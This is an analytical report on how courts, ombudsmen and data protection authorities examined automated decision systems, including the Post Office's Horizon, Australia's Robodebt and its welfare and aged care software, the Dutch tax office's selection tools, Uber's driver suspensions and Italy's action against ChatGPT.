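A High Court judge looked much more closely at how a system worked in the case of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, arguing that faults in the software had caused many of these shortfalls. The Post Office blamed carelessness, mistakes or crime.

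In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), had to answer 15 questions that the two sides had agreed on, including to what extent bugs could cause shortfalls. To answer that question, he needed records of what had gone wrong and people who could interpret them, but he did not have to read the program.

Fujitsu, which designed and ran Horizon, kept a Known Error Log that described recurring problems, and separate incident reports referred to its entries. The subpostmasters' solicitors asked for the log by name in April 2016. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents were not relevant, "if they exist". In October 2016 they accepted that the log existed but still called it irrelevant. By July 2017 the Post Office was arguing that the log belonged to Fujitsu and dealt with minor issues. In October 2017 the Post Office's barrister told the judge, Fraser, that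 the log was a "complete red herring", and gave the example of a printer that works only if you kick it.

Fraser questioned the barrister closely but had no witness from Fujitsu and made no specific order for the log. The barrister then suggested letting both sides' IT experts inspect it. Both experts, including the Post Office's own, found it highly relevant.

English civil courts can have opposing experts write down what they agree on. Jason Coyne, for the subpostmasters, and Dr Worden, for the Post Office, produced four joint statements. In the first, from September 2018, they agreed that bugs in Horizon had caused actual discrepancies in branch accounts and that its automatic checks had sometimes failed. The Post Office could therefore no longer answer every complaint by pointing to those checks.

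The experts' second joint statement listed the alleged bugs in a table, with the evidence of their financial effects and each expert's opinion. The Post Office had acknowledged two bugs before the case began. By the end of the trial, Worden accepted 11, while Coyne counted 29, of which he thought 21 had lasting effects on accounts. With such a table, a judge without technical training can treat the agreed bugs as settled and use the hearing to test the others.

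Fraser also had to judge how the experts worked. Coyne had read about ten times as many log entries and incident reports as Worden, who relied more on statistics. Worden reasoned that bugs costing much less than £18 million in total, roughly the claimants' combined shortfall, could explain little of their losses. Fraser rejected this threshold because it would have narrowed the investigation and nobody had agreed to it. His objection requires no knowledge of software. An error of £24,000 is about 0.1% of £18 million, but it could ruin one subpostmaster.

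Cross-examination brought out more about Horizon's bugs. Torstein Godeseth, a Fujitsu witness, had given written evidence about one named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington. The subpostmaster there had sent £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller one. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the smaller branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Barristers questioned Godeseth about an internal Fujitsu presentation that listed 112 such incidents at 88 branches over about five years. Fraser found his oral evidence truthful and very helpful, but concluded that his written statements, much of which he had taken from a colleague, had left out or misstated important facts.

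In December 2019 the High Court found numerous faults in Horizon and ruled for the subpostmasters, according to *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* by their barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020). The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) records that the Post Office's lawyers thought their client had lost on "virtually every point". The exception was the version of Horizon then in use, which both experts considered relatively robust.

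The method depended on records that Fujitsu had chosen to keep. The experts agreed that the logs gave only a limited view, so a bug that nobody reported could be missing from the table. Fraser left the cause of each claimant's shortfall to be decided in later trials. Disclosure remained difficult to the end. The Post Office produced more than 2,000 further documents in the middle of the trial. It first said that they were about ten years old and came from a forgotten server, but one turned out to date from August 2018.

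### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 in cases based on Horizon data, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Each court tried a single defendant, so it could easily miss the increase.

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it has to prove that it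 worked, according to the Expert Witness Institute.

Defendants had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the system worked. This was hard for subpostmasters, who saw only a shortfall on the screen. The evidence of a bug was in Fujitsu's logs, which the Post Office could get far more easily than they could. Fraser found a note from 2010 in which the writer worried that news of one bug might affect "ongoing legal cases". The judge wrote that there could be no proper explanation for keeping such a bug secret.

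Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the presumption in place. According to Computer Weekly, the government had earlier said it had no plans to review the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry was considering a reform that would cover evidence generated by software, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records. The reform would cover a shortfall calculated by Horizon, but probably not a text message.

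The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed it as a closed call for evidence. The government appears not to have responded by early December, so the presumption still applies.

Academics from PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, want prosecutors and software developers to be required to prove that a system is reliable. They also want prosecutors to treat its known errors as important evidence for the defence. A full technical report for every till receipt or breath test would be expensive, and in many cases nobody disputes the result. A cheaper first step could be to require anyone who relies on disputed software to hand over its error log before the court presumes that the software worked properly. In the Horizon cases, this would have given the subpostmasters something to show an expert.

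### Robodebt in the tribunals and the Federal Court

People could challenge debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme without an error log, because tribunal members only had to compare the department's calculation with the Social Security Act. By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). The scheme continued for another two and a half years.

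The tribunal could set aside the debt of the person who appealed, but its decision did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal also did not normally publish first-level decisions on benefits, so other people with the same problem were unlikely to hear of them. Few people appealed. The government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, many of whom were poor or ill and had no way of knowing that the claims were unlawful.

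The government could have appealed to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have settled the matter for everyone, but it did not. Whatever its reasons, this protected the scheme, because the department risked only one debt at a time before the tribunal instead of all of them at once in court. Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

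In Amato, a test case in the Federal Court, the government consented on 27 November 2019 to declarations that the debt was invalid, so the judge did not have to decide a contested argument. The declarations concerned a single debt, but the government could hardly go on defending other debts it had calculated in the same way.

Lawyers had started a class action, Prygodicz, eight days earlier. The government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunding the money it had collected, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He also declared debts invalid where officials had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady wage. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually prefer a blunder to a conspiracy as the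 explanation.

The Royal Commission published its report two years later, along with thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. Two group members used them to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025. On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation. Because the parties settled again, no court has tried the claim about what officials knew.

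The first settlement shows how much a court depends on what the parties disclose. Murphy used the evidence he had to assess what the officials knew, but many of the documents that supported a different conclusion were still in government files. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers to demand documents, found them. It could not award compensation itself, but its findings led to compensation through the courts.

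### Cost, delay and the need for a claimant

| Case | Who sued | First formal step | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Civil society groups, joined by a union federation | Summons, March 2018 | February 2020 |
| Bridges | One man | Claim, 2018 | August 2020, on appeal |
| Horizon | 555 subpostmasters | Letter of claim, April 2016 | December 2019 |
| Robodebt class action | Six people, for a group of about 648,000 | Claim, November 2019 | Settlement approved June 2021, replaced June 2026 |

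Except for the second Robodebt settlement, these rulings came about one and a half to four years after the first formal step. For most claimants, the harm had begun much earlier. Beach expected the last Robodebt payments by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Courts are a poor way to stop a faulty system quickly unless a judge suspends it during the case.

Legal costs vary widely. The Hague court ordered the State to pay the SyRI claimants €3,250.51, including €1,900.50 for lawyers' fees under a standard scale. The reasonable legal costs of the Robodebt class action came to A$8.4 million by the first settlement. The law firm charged no fee unless it won and promised to cover the claimants if the court ordered them to pay the government's costs. Murphy thought nobody could have brought the case otherwise. People with small debts rarely find such a firm, and a single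 wrong decision about a few hundred euros will seldom justify litigation over training data.

Claimants also determine what the court examines. The SyRI groups challenged a law, so the judges did not have to determine whether the model treated immigrants worse. An audit office can choose to test for this.

Once a case is under way, however, a court has powers that most oversight bodies lack. The judges in The Hague removed the binding effect of the SyRI rules for the claimants, whereas the Australian Ombudsman could only make recommendations about Robodebt. Courts also allow cross-examination, which is just as valuable. Godeseth's written statements, like the letters that Australian officials sent to the Ombudsman, were confident and left out awkward facts. He corrected his account when a barrister questioned him about Fujitsu's own documents, one after another. Oversight bodies that can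 summon witnesses could question officials in the same way if they have already obtained the documents.

An oversight body can also share what it knows in a case someone else has brought. In Bridges, the Information Commissioner's barrister argued before the Court of Appeal that the police had failed to assess the risk of racial and gender bias. France's Defender of Rights has submitted observations in the family benefits case. If Australia's acting Ombudsman had referred income averaging to the tribunal, its members would have considered the method behind the whole scheme, and their opinion would have been harder to ignore than 29 decisions about individual debts.

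## Following up after a finding

A judgment or an oversight report describes a system as it was when someone examined it. The agency may since have retrained, replaced or repaired the model, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Australia's employment department fixed two errors in the software that penalises job seekers. Those errors had kept 1,165 people in the strictest phase of the scheme for too long. The fixes caused a third error and 99 wrong penalties for 73 people, according to the timeline in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

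The law can also change after a finding. The Dutch data protection authority decided that the GDPR's strict rule on fully automated decisions did not cover the childcare benefits risk model. Three years later, the EU Court of Justice issued its credit score ruling. In 2025 the authority asked the tax office to test all its selection software against the GDPR rule.

Few oversight bodies have the staff to re-examine every version of every system. They mostly depend on agencies to test their own software, and an agency has little to gain from finding that its software is unlawful.

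### Recommendations, fines, orders and supervision

| Measure | What the agency has to do | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Decide whether to accept it | The agency can refuse | Australian Ombudsman on job seekers' payments, 2025 |
| Fine | Pay for a past breach | Other systems stay as they are | Dutch tax office, 2021 and 2022 |
| Order | Change or stop a named practice | The regulator must first prove what is wrong | CNIL on French university admissions, 2017 |
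| Continuing supervision | Report progress and show its tests | It takes years, and people remain exposed in the meantime | Dutch tax office, 2025 onwards |

In October 2022 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that Australian agencies had accepted 73 of 77 recommendations, carried out 67 "fully or partially", which can cover very different amounts of work, and done nothing about six. The Ombudsman's staff now assess separately whether an agency has completed the recommended action and whether that action has achieved the intended result. For example, an agency that rewrites a confusing letter has completed the action, but it achieves the result only if people understand the new letter.

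A fine on a ministry moves money from one public budget to another. By April 2022, the Dutch data protection authority had fined the finance minister €6.45 million over nationality data and the fraud blacklist. Three years later, it still doubted that the tax office could justify its other selection software.

### The Dutch tax office's selection tools

After its 2020 report on childcare benefits, the authority left the tax office to search for further unlawful uses itself, but in about 2024 it placed the office under closer supervision. On 8 August 2025 it wrote that it had serious concerns about whether the tax office could show an objective justification for the criteria in its selection tools, which help decide, among other things, which tax returns to check. It "urgently" requested a plan for testing them.

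The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that the authority considered more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms illegal. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) says this was half of them, so the tax office probably had about a hundred. The tax office called the conclusion exaggerated, because the authority had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the GDPR.

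The tax office was right that a serious concern is not a formal finding, and the authority cannot impose a fine based on one. But the headline reflected the letter more accurately than the tax office suggested. The tax office has to justify any unequal treatment, so a tool with no documented justification would probably be unlawful if it disadvantages one group. The authority would still have to show that disadvantage for each tool.

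The tax office delivered its plan on 1 December 2025, the deadline. In a letter of 23 February 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the authority called the plan a "solid basis" whose success would depend on how the tax office carried it out.

Under the plan, the tax office does the testing. Teams with legal, technical and ethical knowledge check every automated selection tool against discrimination law, the GDPR and the general rules of administrative law. They also look for tools that lack a legal basis. New tools have to go through the same process. The tax office wants to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risk to citizens and small businesses by 31 December 2026, with repairs to follow.

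The authority follows the tax office's progress and uses a standardised method to recheck its tests and repairs. It considers it essential that the tax office test the high-risk and very high-risk tools in 2026, and pays particular attention to tools that select vulnerable groups for extra checks.

What the authority learns from rechecks depends on how many it does and who picks them. Suppose the tax office tests 60 tools and does six of the tests badly. If the authority rechecks ten of them at random, it has about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one bad test. With 20, the chance rises to 92%. These odds no longer apply if the tax office chooses which tests to show. In some cases the authority also needs to look at the underlying data, because a well-written report can rest on the wrong comparison.

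### Whether the regulator became a consultant

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, accused the authority of acting as the tax office's consultant. It objected to the almost apologetic tone of the August letter, in which the authority acknowledged that it was asking for extensive work. The group pointed out that, under the GDPR, the tax office should have done this work before it started using the algorithms. The tax office had also openly admitted for years that it did not comply with the regulation.

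Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says supervision is working. In the February letter, it credited the tax office with stronger central control and progress towards a single set of criteria for judging its tools. It accepted that the tax office needs automated risk selection to do its job, but warned that delays, including in repairs, could lead to heavier enforcement.

Supervision is the more realistic way to cover 50 tools. The authority spent years on a nationality case that involved a single risk model, so it could not investigate each tool that thoroughly. A blanket ban would be quicker, but the authority would have to defend banning tools it had not examined.

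Bits of Freedom has the better argument about what should happen before the tools are tested. The deadline for testing the riskiest tools is almost 17 months after the August letter, and people can face a discriminatory check throughout that period. The authority could have asked the tax office to suspend any tool that had no written justification and to select those cases at random instead, as the Dutch student finance agency did.

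The authority's threat will matter most if the tax office misses the deadline, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026. A regulator may find it awkward to punish an agency for being slow to carry out a plan the regulator approved. Publishing the result for each tool would make it harder for either the regulator or the agency to let a deadline pass unnoticed.

### A change in the law that never reached the software

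To receive income support, Australian job seekers must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people who repeatedly fail to do so enter a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks before applying again.

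Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if they found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse. Officials did not consider the new question either. In this way, 964 people lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

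The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, told the Ombudsman's office about the problem in late November 2024. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an own-motion investigation in February 2025. His staff obtained written answers, emails and planning documents from DEWR and from Services Australia, which pays the benefits.

The investigators found that DEWR's policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia noticed the change from "must" to "may" in April 2021. It asked for details and called a meeting "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that processes would stay the same, and the investigators could find no further concerns raised by Services Australia.

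Quality checks also missed the error. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its business rules, but the Ombudsman's staff could not establish that anyone compared those rules with the law. Services Australia looked for decisions the law did not support, but it assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. Anderson wrote that DEWR had apparently passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

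The Commonwealth Ombudsman formally concluded that the two agencies had acted contrary to law. His first recommendation was that DEWR not resume cancellations until its secretary was satisfied that the policies, processes and systems would comply with the law. The agencies accepted all seven recommendations, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

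The Ombudsman's staff made this finding without testing the software. To see the conflict, they only needed to know that the law said "may" and that the program left no room for a choice. Finding the framework's other errors required people who could examine the computer system, which the consultancy Deloitte did from December 2024 to June 2025. The resulting *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), published by DEWR, concluded that the system had become increasingly unstable and that nobody could vouch for its decisions. Anderson cited the review in August. In September DEWR replaced the published version to correct references and footnotes, so an oversight body that relies on an outside review should check the review's sources.

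Anderson published a second report in December 2025, on whether the cancellations had been fair. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department. The government promised A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, but welfare advocates criticised its response (The Point, 2026).

### The aged care assessment tool

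On 1 November 2025 Australia introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much help older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority. The health department says the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI. Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), but the current law does not.

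When the Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the aged care tool in April 2026, critics objected that the office would not examine the tool itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, made the same objection in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026).

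The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 went well beyond individual complaints, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It covered the legal rules, the preparation of the aged-care decision tool and what the public could learn about it. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. But the office did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people got the wrong result.

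The department defended the tool by pointing out that it had tried out the questions 22,000 times in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department published information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the report appeared. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

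An oversight body could estimate the error rate without any programmers. It could draw 400 recent assessments at random, have two experienced clinicians judge each one without seeing the tool's result, and count the cases where both disagreed with the tool. If there were eight such cases, or 2%, the true rate would probably lie between about 1% and 4%. The minister expects about half a million assessments this year, so roughly 5,000 to 20,000 people would get a doubtful result. Clinicians may share a tendency to be generous, so their disagreement with the tool would not prove an error in each case. The estimate would still have given the government something more specific to answer than a finding of unreasonable administration.

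The government accepted six of the ten recommendations, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle". But the department only "noted" the most important one, a power to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests, so the minister's description seems generous.

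Instead, the government is introducing a narrower procedure on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool cannot properly assess someone with complex conditions, a department official can agree to use another method. Someone with ordinary needs may not qualify, even if their result is plainly wrong. An assessor who enters the answers but cannot change the result has no control over the decision. Rae nonetheless argued that there had always been human oversight, because a person carries out every assessment. He had a stronger point about speed, since the median wait for an assessment had fallen from as long as ten months under the old system to under a month.

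In November, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. That review may test the algorithm, which the Ombudsman did not do.

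### How the Ombudsman's work has changed since 2017

| | Robodebt, 2017 | Job seekers' payments, 2025 | Aged care tool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion on the law | Left out of the published report | Cancellations were unlawful | The law itself prevents an override |
| Office tested the results | No | No | No |
| What happened to the system | Continued until 2019 | Cancellations had already stopped | Remains in use |

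The biggest improvement is that the office now publishes its legal conclusions. In 2025 Anderson also treated missing evidence more strictly than the office had in 2017. When DEWR described its consultation on the new law but supplied no proof, he wrote that he could not be satisfied it had a proper process.

The 2025 investigation was also much easier because DEWR had reported the problem itself and stopped the cancellations, whereas the departments behind Robodebt were defending a scheme that the government wanted to keep. Anderson's report mentions no use of the office's new remote access to records, so the 2025 powers remain untested against an uncooperative agency.

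The two recent cases also show how much a finding depends on the statute. Parliament had given officials discretion over job seekers' payments, but the automated system operated without it, so the Ombudsman could call the result unlawful. In aged care, the law gave assessors no power to change the tool's decisions. The Ombudsman could criticise how the department ran the system, but had to ask the government to change the law so that those decisions could be overridden.

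### Australia's planned law and monitoring body

In 2023 the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, published algorithms and a way to seek review. It also recommended giving a new or existing body the power to "monitor and audit" such systems, including their technical aspects and fairness, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government committed only to considering such a body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

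A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In August 2025 the government was still "considering" a framework (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work to develop one (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

Waiting for this law has also delayed a narrower protection. In 2022 Parliament required DEWR's secretary to issue rules protecting people who use online employment services, covering matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice. After the Royal Commission, she postponed them so that they would fit the government-wide framework. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that there were still no rules, and pointed out that the secretary could have issued them and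 revised them later.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. She said the government had accepted the two recommendations but implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Her bill would require agencies to assess the risks before automating a decision, and would require a human override for high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit functions, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Such bills rarely pass without the government's support. As of early December, neither her bill nor a government law appears to have passed, and the monitoring body does not exist.

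Giving the audit work to the Ombudsman would have advantages, because the office already receives the complaints and has legal access to the records. But the office has not tested the results of any of the three systems in the table. An auditor meant to examine technical aspects and fairness would need statisticians and engineers, and a budget to keep them.

In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Whether this regulator would audit departments' automated decisions may depend on how the government defines AI. Robodebt and the job seeker software follow rules that people wrote, and the health department says the aged care tool does too, so a regulator limited to AI could miss all three.

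## Investigating companies' AI under data protection law

The Dutch finance minister accepted the data protection authority's findings on childcare benefits, but a company has more reason to contest an authority's findings. It may refuse to explain its software because competitors could copy it, keep its engineers and servers in another country, and spend years appealing against a fine. It can also change its product during an inquiry. Authorities have faced these obstacles when investigating companies that use software to make decisions about people and, more recently, developers of general-purpose AI models.

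### Uber's automated suspensions

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut off drivers' accounts. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority confirmed the decision on 21 August, and the European Data Protection Board published an official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, in October.

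The case began when PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, helped drivers in France retrieve the data Uber held about them, as the association describes in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, then complained to France's CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021.

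The CNIL could not lead the investigation. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads, and Uber's is in Amsterdam. The CNIL helped its Dutch counterpart analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision.

Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found that the software permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The GDPR lets a company score and remove its drivers, but the authority found no human involvement in these decisions between 2018 and 2022, which breached the rule on fully automated decisions. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions. As in the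 childcare benefits case, the authority did not need to measure the software's accuracy.

Uber disputes some of the facts, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. As of August, neither side had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The official summaries give the authority's conclusion but not the logs, manuals or interviews behind it, so outsiders cannot yet judge who is right about the drivers with low ratings. The best evidence would be Uber's own records, which, if staff reviewed these cases, should show who opened each file, when, and how often that person disagreed with the software.

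The company also called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes removals in other years or for other reasons, and all temporary suspensions. The authority has not published its own total.

### A reviewer who changes nothing

In a separate lawsuit, four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for fraud took the company to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled in April 2023. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its fraud software applied dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at other facts as well.

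The court asked what the two employees had contributed. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. They concluded that the software had in effect decided alone. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before dismissing him. An investigator without technical training can apply the same test by asking for the reviewers' notes and any messages to the person concerned, because a protocol that requires a careful check does not prove that anyone made one.

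Uber had also refused to explain the decisions, arguing that its fraud detection methods were trade secrets. The court held that this did not justify withholding all meaningful information. Uber still did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the company had supplied more information about its human reviews but nothing meaningful about the software's logic. The daily penalty gave Uber little incentive to comply quickly, since at its 2025 turnover the company takes in €4,000 in about three seconds.

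In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to withhold explanations by claiming trade secrecy. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person, and if it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the authority or court instead of simply refusing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An authority can then examine the material in confidence and decide how much the person should see. But someone at the authority has to understand the material well enough to distinguish valuable secrets from information that would only embarrass the company.

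### Appeals and changing products

The French drivers' complaint has led to three Dutch fines.

| Decision | Fine | Breach | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Poor information for drivers and obstacles to getting their data | Uber is contesting it |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards | Under appeal, with payment suspended |
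| August 2026 | €825 million | Automated decisions and poor information about them | Under appeal |

Six years after the complaint, the fines total almost €1.125 billion and all three remain in dispute. Euronews (2024) reported that Uber's appeal suspended the second fine until a final decision. Such disputes are common. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

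A company has good financial reasons to appeal. The GDPR caps fines for these breaches at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which put Uber's maximum fine at about €1.78 billion. Its fine was less than half of that, or roughly a week's turnover. Even an expensive legal team costs very little by comparison, and a delay of several years is also worth money.

The fine also came about four years after the conduct it punished. Uber told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, in *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that the breaches have stopped. This is a reason not to order further changes, but a weak argument against a fine, because a company could otherwise run an unlawful system until an inquiry became serious and then replace it without penalty.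 Drivers who lost income in 2019 have not recovered it, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

The law may change before the appeals end. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the GDPR's rule on automated decisions so that a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. PPC Land points out that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed rule.

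### Automated recruitment in the United Kingdom

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a quicker and less confrontational route when it looked into hiring software. More than 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, which it published in March 2026. An audit in 2024 had covered the developers of such software, so this inquiry focused on the companies that use it.

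In a passage quoted by the legal directory Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely" making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Some did not realise this and, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, may have wrongly believed that their tools only supported decisions that people made.

A company can easily mistake software that makes decisions for a support tool. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software scores their answers, and a recruiter reads the 40 highest-scoring applications and invites five people to an interview. The company describes the software as a support tool because the recruiter chose those five. But the software alone rejected the other 360 applicants, whom no person considered. An investigator can discover this by asking how many of the rejected applications anyone opened.

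The regulator also found that many employers' data protection impact assessments, the written risk analyses that the law requires for risky uses of personal data, were not detailed enough. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO ordered some employers to fix their practices and that 16 companies had acted on its recommendations. These results came faster than those of the six-year proceedings against Uber.

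But employers can decline to take part in a voluntary inquiry, much as several departments in New South Wales ignored the Ombudsman's survey, and those that suspect they are breaking the law have good reason to decline. The 30 employers that took part therefore probably comply better than average, and practices elsewhere may be worse. Conversations and impact assessments can show who makes a decision, but showing whether a tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men requires a bias test.

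The UK also relaxed its rules as the inquiry was ending. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) says the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made automated decisions more straightforward for firms. Employers can now usually let software reject applicants if they offer the same safeguards as public authorities, such as human review. An employer that wrongly thinks a person makes its decisions will not offer these safeguards, so the ICO's main finding still matters under the new law.

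### ChatGPT in Italy

Uber's software applied rules and thresholds to identifiable drivers. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, runs on general-purpose AI models trained on huge amounts of internet text, including information about people who have never used the service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT.

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April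 the Garante listed what the company had to change, and the service returned on 28 April with clearer information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with people, had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 fault, and had no proper age check. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

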